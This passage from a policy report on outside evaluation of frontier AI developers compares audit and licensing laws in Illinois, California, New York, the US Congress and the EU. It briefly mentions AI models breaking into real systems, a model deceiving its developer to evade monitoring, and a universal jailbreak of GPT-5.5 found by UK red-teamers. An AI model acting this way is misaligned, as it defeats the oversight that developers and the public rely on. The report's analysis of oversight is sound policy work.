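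Outsiders could not have made other findings however long they waited. Testing a public model cannot show that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, that a company's public risk report understated what its internal data showed, or what hundreds of OpenAI's agents wrote to each other before and during an attack.

The clearest effects on developers so far have been on their documents and records. After METR reviewed the February 11 version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March 3 version, and it expected a similar update after its May review. METR's request for transcripts in August led Anthropic to find the fourth case of a model breaking into a real system. These effects improve what the companies know and tell the public, but none was a decision to delay a model or restrict its use.

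There is no good public evidence that any of METR's findings stopped a training run or postponed a release. Companies rarely explain such decisions in full, so a private warning could have had an effect unknown to outsiders. An evaluator could make its influence easier to judge by recording its recommendations before a decision and publishing the company's response afterwards.

The November assessment may provide a clearer case. Cotra, who read the report but did not present herself as an author, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against that policy and its new safety and security measures. To show that METR's work influenced those measures, Anthropic would have to say which ones it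 had already planned.

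## Making outside evaluation compulsory

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to let them in, and neither company has to act on what they find. A law could add five things to such an arrangement:

- a duty to admit evaluators
- a licence that the state can refuse or withdraw
- protection from retaliation, for evaluators and for employees who talk to them
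- minimum standards for access and reporting
- a consequence when a finding is bad

The table shows which of these the main instruments supplied as of December 2026, including provisions that had not yet taken effect.

| Instrument | Duty to admit evaluators | Licensing | Protection from retaliation | Access and reporting | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, signed | Voluntary pledge | None | None | Evaluator reports to a board committee | Company promises to fix the problem |
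| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Yearly audit from 2028 | None | Some of the developer's employees | Rules for both, with redactions | Fines for breaking the law |
| California SB 813, enacted | None | Optional, with criteria due by 2028 | None | Evaluator describes its methods to the state | A court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405, enacted | None | Compulsory registration from 2029 | The auditor's own employees | Report must state gaps in access | None for the developer |
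| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | None | None | None | Developer's own disclosures | Fines for breaking disclosure rules |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Independent audits | Yes | Not among the duties its sponsors list | Audits and incident reports | Government could suspend a model in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Access when the European Commission demands it | None, but the Commission appoints its experts | People who report breaches | Access can include source code | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

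### A pledge without a schedule

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

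The companies promised four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will both check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. Unlike pre-release tests, the pledge also covers training.

Each company can still choose its own evaluator and decide how often to invite it. The accord doesn't define independence, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

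### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to make such a promise a legal duty, when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The audit rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 1, 2028, they must each hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, models will be able to handle tasks about nine times as long by that date as in December 2026.

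Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. If the term covers only shares, Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business group. Goodfire could audit OpenAI even if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, because the rule doesn't cover an auditor's ties to the developer's rivals. The audit report would have to disclose job talks between the developer and a member of the audit team as a conflict, but the talks wouldn't disqualify anyone.

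The auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR needed Anthropic's permission to compare the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, whereas an auditor in Illinois could insist on seeing both. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits on notes would make it hard to compare one year's evidence with the next year's.

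Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that affects security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the Act gives them no clear right to see what the developer removed. Illinois therefore relies on the auditor to judge the redactions, but does not explicitly require the auditor to say whether the redactions mislead readers.

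The audit is also limited in scope. Developers write their own safety frameworks. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including risks from internal use, but sets no maximum level of risk. An auditor could truthfully report, without testing any models, that a company had followed all its rules, even if those rules were too weak.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as the maximum fine. The fine matters less to a large developer than the publicity. The Act does not let Illinois stop a model because of a bad report.

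Some provisions bring the state closer to continuous oversight by letting it learn of some problems between audits, though mostly from the developers themselves. Every three months, developers must normally send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

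### Registering auditors in California and disclosure in New York

California set rules for AI auditors before it required any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but it must not depend on that company in its operations or management. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements and security lapses.

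SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The first draft contained a much stronger incentive. It would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). In the final law, an audit under one of the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change is sensible because immunity would have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable.

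The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has the more precise rules on independence. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits needed for compliance with state law. Several of the rules would settle questions that AEF-1 leaves open:

- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the company employed them in a role with material responsibility for its subject.
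- An auditor may not assess its own work, including a system it helped design or operate.
- An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count.

The first rule would have barred the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic from a covered audit of the company. The third would probably exclude Goodfire from auditing OpenAI models it had helped to correct. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped this, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's own standards instead.

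AB 1405 also requires the audit report to state any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But the law applies only to audits needed to comply with state law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California does not require independent audits of frontier developers. Unless that changes, the law will have little effect on frontier AI.

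New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is weaker still on outside evaluation. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and describe how they use outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any, so it doesn't define auditor independence or set an audit schedule. The state can fine companies that break the disclosure rules, but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

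### Who the laws protect from retaliation

The dismissals at OpenAI raised the question of whether employees can safely help outside evaluators. Illinois protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The auditor is not on that list, so an employee who told only the auditor about a hidden problem would have to look for protection in other laws. Adding auditors would be a small amendment and would make interviews considerably more useful.

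California's 2025 frontier AI law allows such employees to sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. AB 1405 protects people who work for an auditor and report its misconduct. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions. None of these state laws prevents a developer from replacing an auditor after a harsh report, so even where the fee is fixed, auditors still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again.

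The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive can cover contractors as well as employees, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. It might therefore protect an evaluator who reported that a developer had broken the law, but probably not one who published an unflattering finding about lawful conduct.

### The federal bill and the European powers

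Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, describes duties that increase with a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Licensed verification organisations would compete for the work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for this model, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its judgements failed in practice. It also approves of the bill not writing any one testing method into law.

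An earlier discussion draft would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Fathom wants the government to be able to make a company close a gap in its safeguards before disaster is imminent. Fathom is right, because most audit findings concern weaknesses that have not yet caused an emergency.

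The bill has support from at least one company it would regulate. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. But as of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

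It could also replace stronger state rules, since its sponsors want one national standard for audits and reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined more than a dozen other organisations in urging the Senate to let states go further (ARI, 2026). They also asked for compulsory, independent audits and for safety standards that the government writes and enforces. A single standard would spare developers several overlapping audits. Illinois has offered another way to avoid this overlap, by accepting compliance with a federal law that requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

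The European Union already has most of the powers that American legislators are debating. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint experts, who must be independent of any AI provider. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or by other means. Evaluations have no fixed schedule, but the Commission can conduct one when a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

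If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times the Illinois fine for a first violation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

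A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds regular outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators examine models with systemic risk, alongside their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. If they find nobody, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk. This second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company could qualify for it by offering unattractive terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

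The main gap in Europe's rules is that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the European market. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during training may therefore fall outside these powers, at least until the developer releases the model.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked governments to make testing compulsory, three months before he proposed embedded evaluators. He had previously supported laws that required only disclosure, because nobody yet knew which tests would catch the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate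 the other three.

The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would restrict this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He also wanted developers to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

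Amodei modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. He argued that frontier models, like aircraft, are valuable but could kill many people if their makers design or operate them badly. The comparison supports independent approval before use and a power to withdraw that approval later. It also supports putting the burden of proof on developers, since an aircraft manufacturer must show that its aircraft is safe and the FAA doesn't have to prove that it will crash.

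It works less well for measurement. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't confirm this by flying, so they calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and backup systems. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that an AI agent causes a disaster less than once in a billion hours, evaluators would need three billion hours without a disaster. At Anthropic's 720,000 agent-hours a day, that would take more than 11 years, even with a perfect monitor, and the model would have changed many times by then.

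The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest that endangered the public. Amodei's private evaluators would not be the developer's employees, an important difference, but they would need protection from the developer's influence over their contracts.

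Power over a model's release also wouldn't cover its use inside the company that developed it. Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators would partly fill this gap, but it wouldn't give the evaluators any legal power.

### What the British government could not check in GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute rated it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop the public from using these abilities. In six hours of expert red-teaming, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many requests.

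OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not run the tests needed to verify it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word. It acknowledged that the safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI also monitored users and could ban them.

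The institute showed it had the skill by breaking the safeguards within a working day, but it had no chance to repeat the test and no power to delay the release until it had done so. A law could provide both by requiring developers to give evaluators the exact version customers will get, and to allow time for a retest if they change the safeguards.

American evaluators have a similar legal weakness. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month would give evaluators roughly the 20 working days that AEF-1 suggests, far more than SecureBio's four. But the review is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity and national security, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*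 (2026).

Politics can also disrupt a government evaluator. Transformer relayed a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was completing the formalities. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall may be a good director, but an agency whose leadership depends on a minister's preferences is not fully independent, even if it takes no money from developers. The June discussion draft in Congress would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have been enough to ease a staff shortage but would not have reduced political pressure.

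### Government, licensed firms or the market

Governments can compel access and act on what they find, but they have trouble hiring specialists and are exposed to political pressure. Licensed private evaluators can draw on more of the available expertise and check each other's work. But licensing didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat while the factories they audited chose and paid them. Illinois has the same weakness, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

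Market demand could produce some audits without a legal requirement. A bank, for example, might refuse to let an AI agent into its systems without an outside audit. SB 813 adds a small incentive, because a developer could use an audit as evidence in court. But customers have little reason to pay for evidence about harm to strangers, or about models a developer uses only internally.

A division of labour looks better than any of the three alone. The government would set the access rules, choose the evaluator and decide what happens after a finding. Private specialists, paid from a levy, would do most of the technical work. Illinois has the beginnings of such a levy, since it already charges large developers for the cost of administering its Act, though the money doesn't pay for audits.

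### Objections to compulsory audits

Writing today's tests into law would be a mistake, because they quickly become outdated. If a statute passed in January 2026 had named METR's enlarged task suite, by May it would have required a test that could no longer measure the best models. Legislators can instead write requirements for access, independence and publication into law and let evaluators choose the tests. Illinois does this by referring to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But few such standards exist for frontier AI, and a vague rule makes it easier to hire a lenient auditor. A reasonable compromise is to have an agency set the criteria and update them regularly, as California's must for IVOs.

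Audit fees are small for the companies involved. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the Illinois threshold. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors split $5 million through registration fees, each would pay $250,000 a year, which could drive out small nonprofits. California could lower the fee for them or charge developers instead.

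Delay could cost far more. If a new model would raise a company's yearly revenue of $20 billion by 10%, postponing it for a month would cost about $170 million in revenue. Customers would also wait longer for its benefits, including help in finding and repairing security flaws. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois doesn't hold up releases, but Amodei's proposal could. Evaluators who had followed the model since training could decide faster, and a legal deadline would stop them from delaying indefinitely. A check that can stop a dangerous release would still cause some delay.

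Small companies may suspect that the largest developers want rules only they can afford. Amodei's company would gain if compulsory testing held back its rivals, and SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. Revenue thresholds protect most small developers from the cost, and publishing the criteria makes favouritism easier to spot. Licensing could also protect established evaluators from competition, so the criteria should be competence and independence, not how long an organisation has existed.

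The public may also trust a certificate too much. If an auditor reports that a developer followed its own framework, the press could easily present this as a finding that the developer's models are safe. AB 1405's requirement to state the audit's limits helps, as do the disclaimers in both Californian laws that the state is not endorsing anyone. Legislators could also require auditors to begin each report with a standard sentence stating the level of assurance and whether anyone tested the models. This wouldn't prevent careless headlines, but companies would find it harder to encourage them.

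Finally, compulsory audits could produce good reports that nobody acts on. Bank examiners at JPMorgan had the evidence and the legal power to respond, but failed to. The EU can restrict a model, and the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency suspension, but Illinois can only impose fines. A useful intermediate step would be to require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, and let the regulator limit internal use or stop a release if the answer was inadequate.

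Giving evaluators that power would put them under much more pressure, since a single report could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be better for the evaluator to establish the facts and a public authority to decide, with a quick appeal to a court. If a dangerous model wasn't stopped, the public could then tell whether the evaluator had missed something or the authority had chosen not to act.
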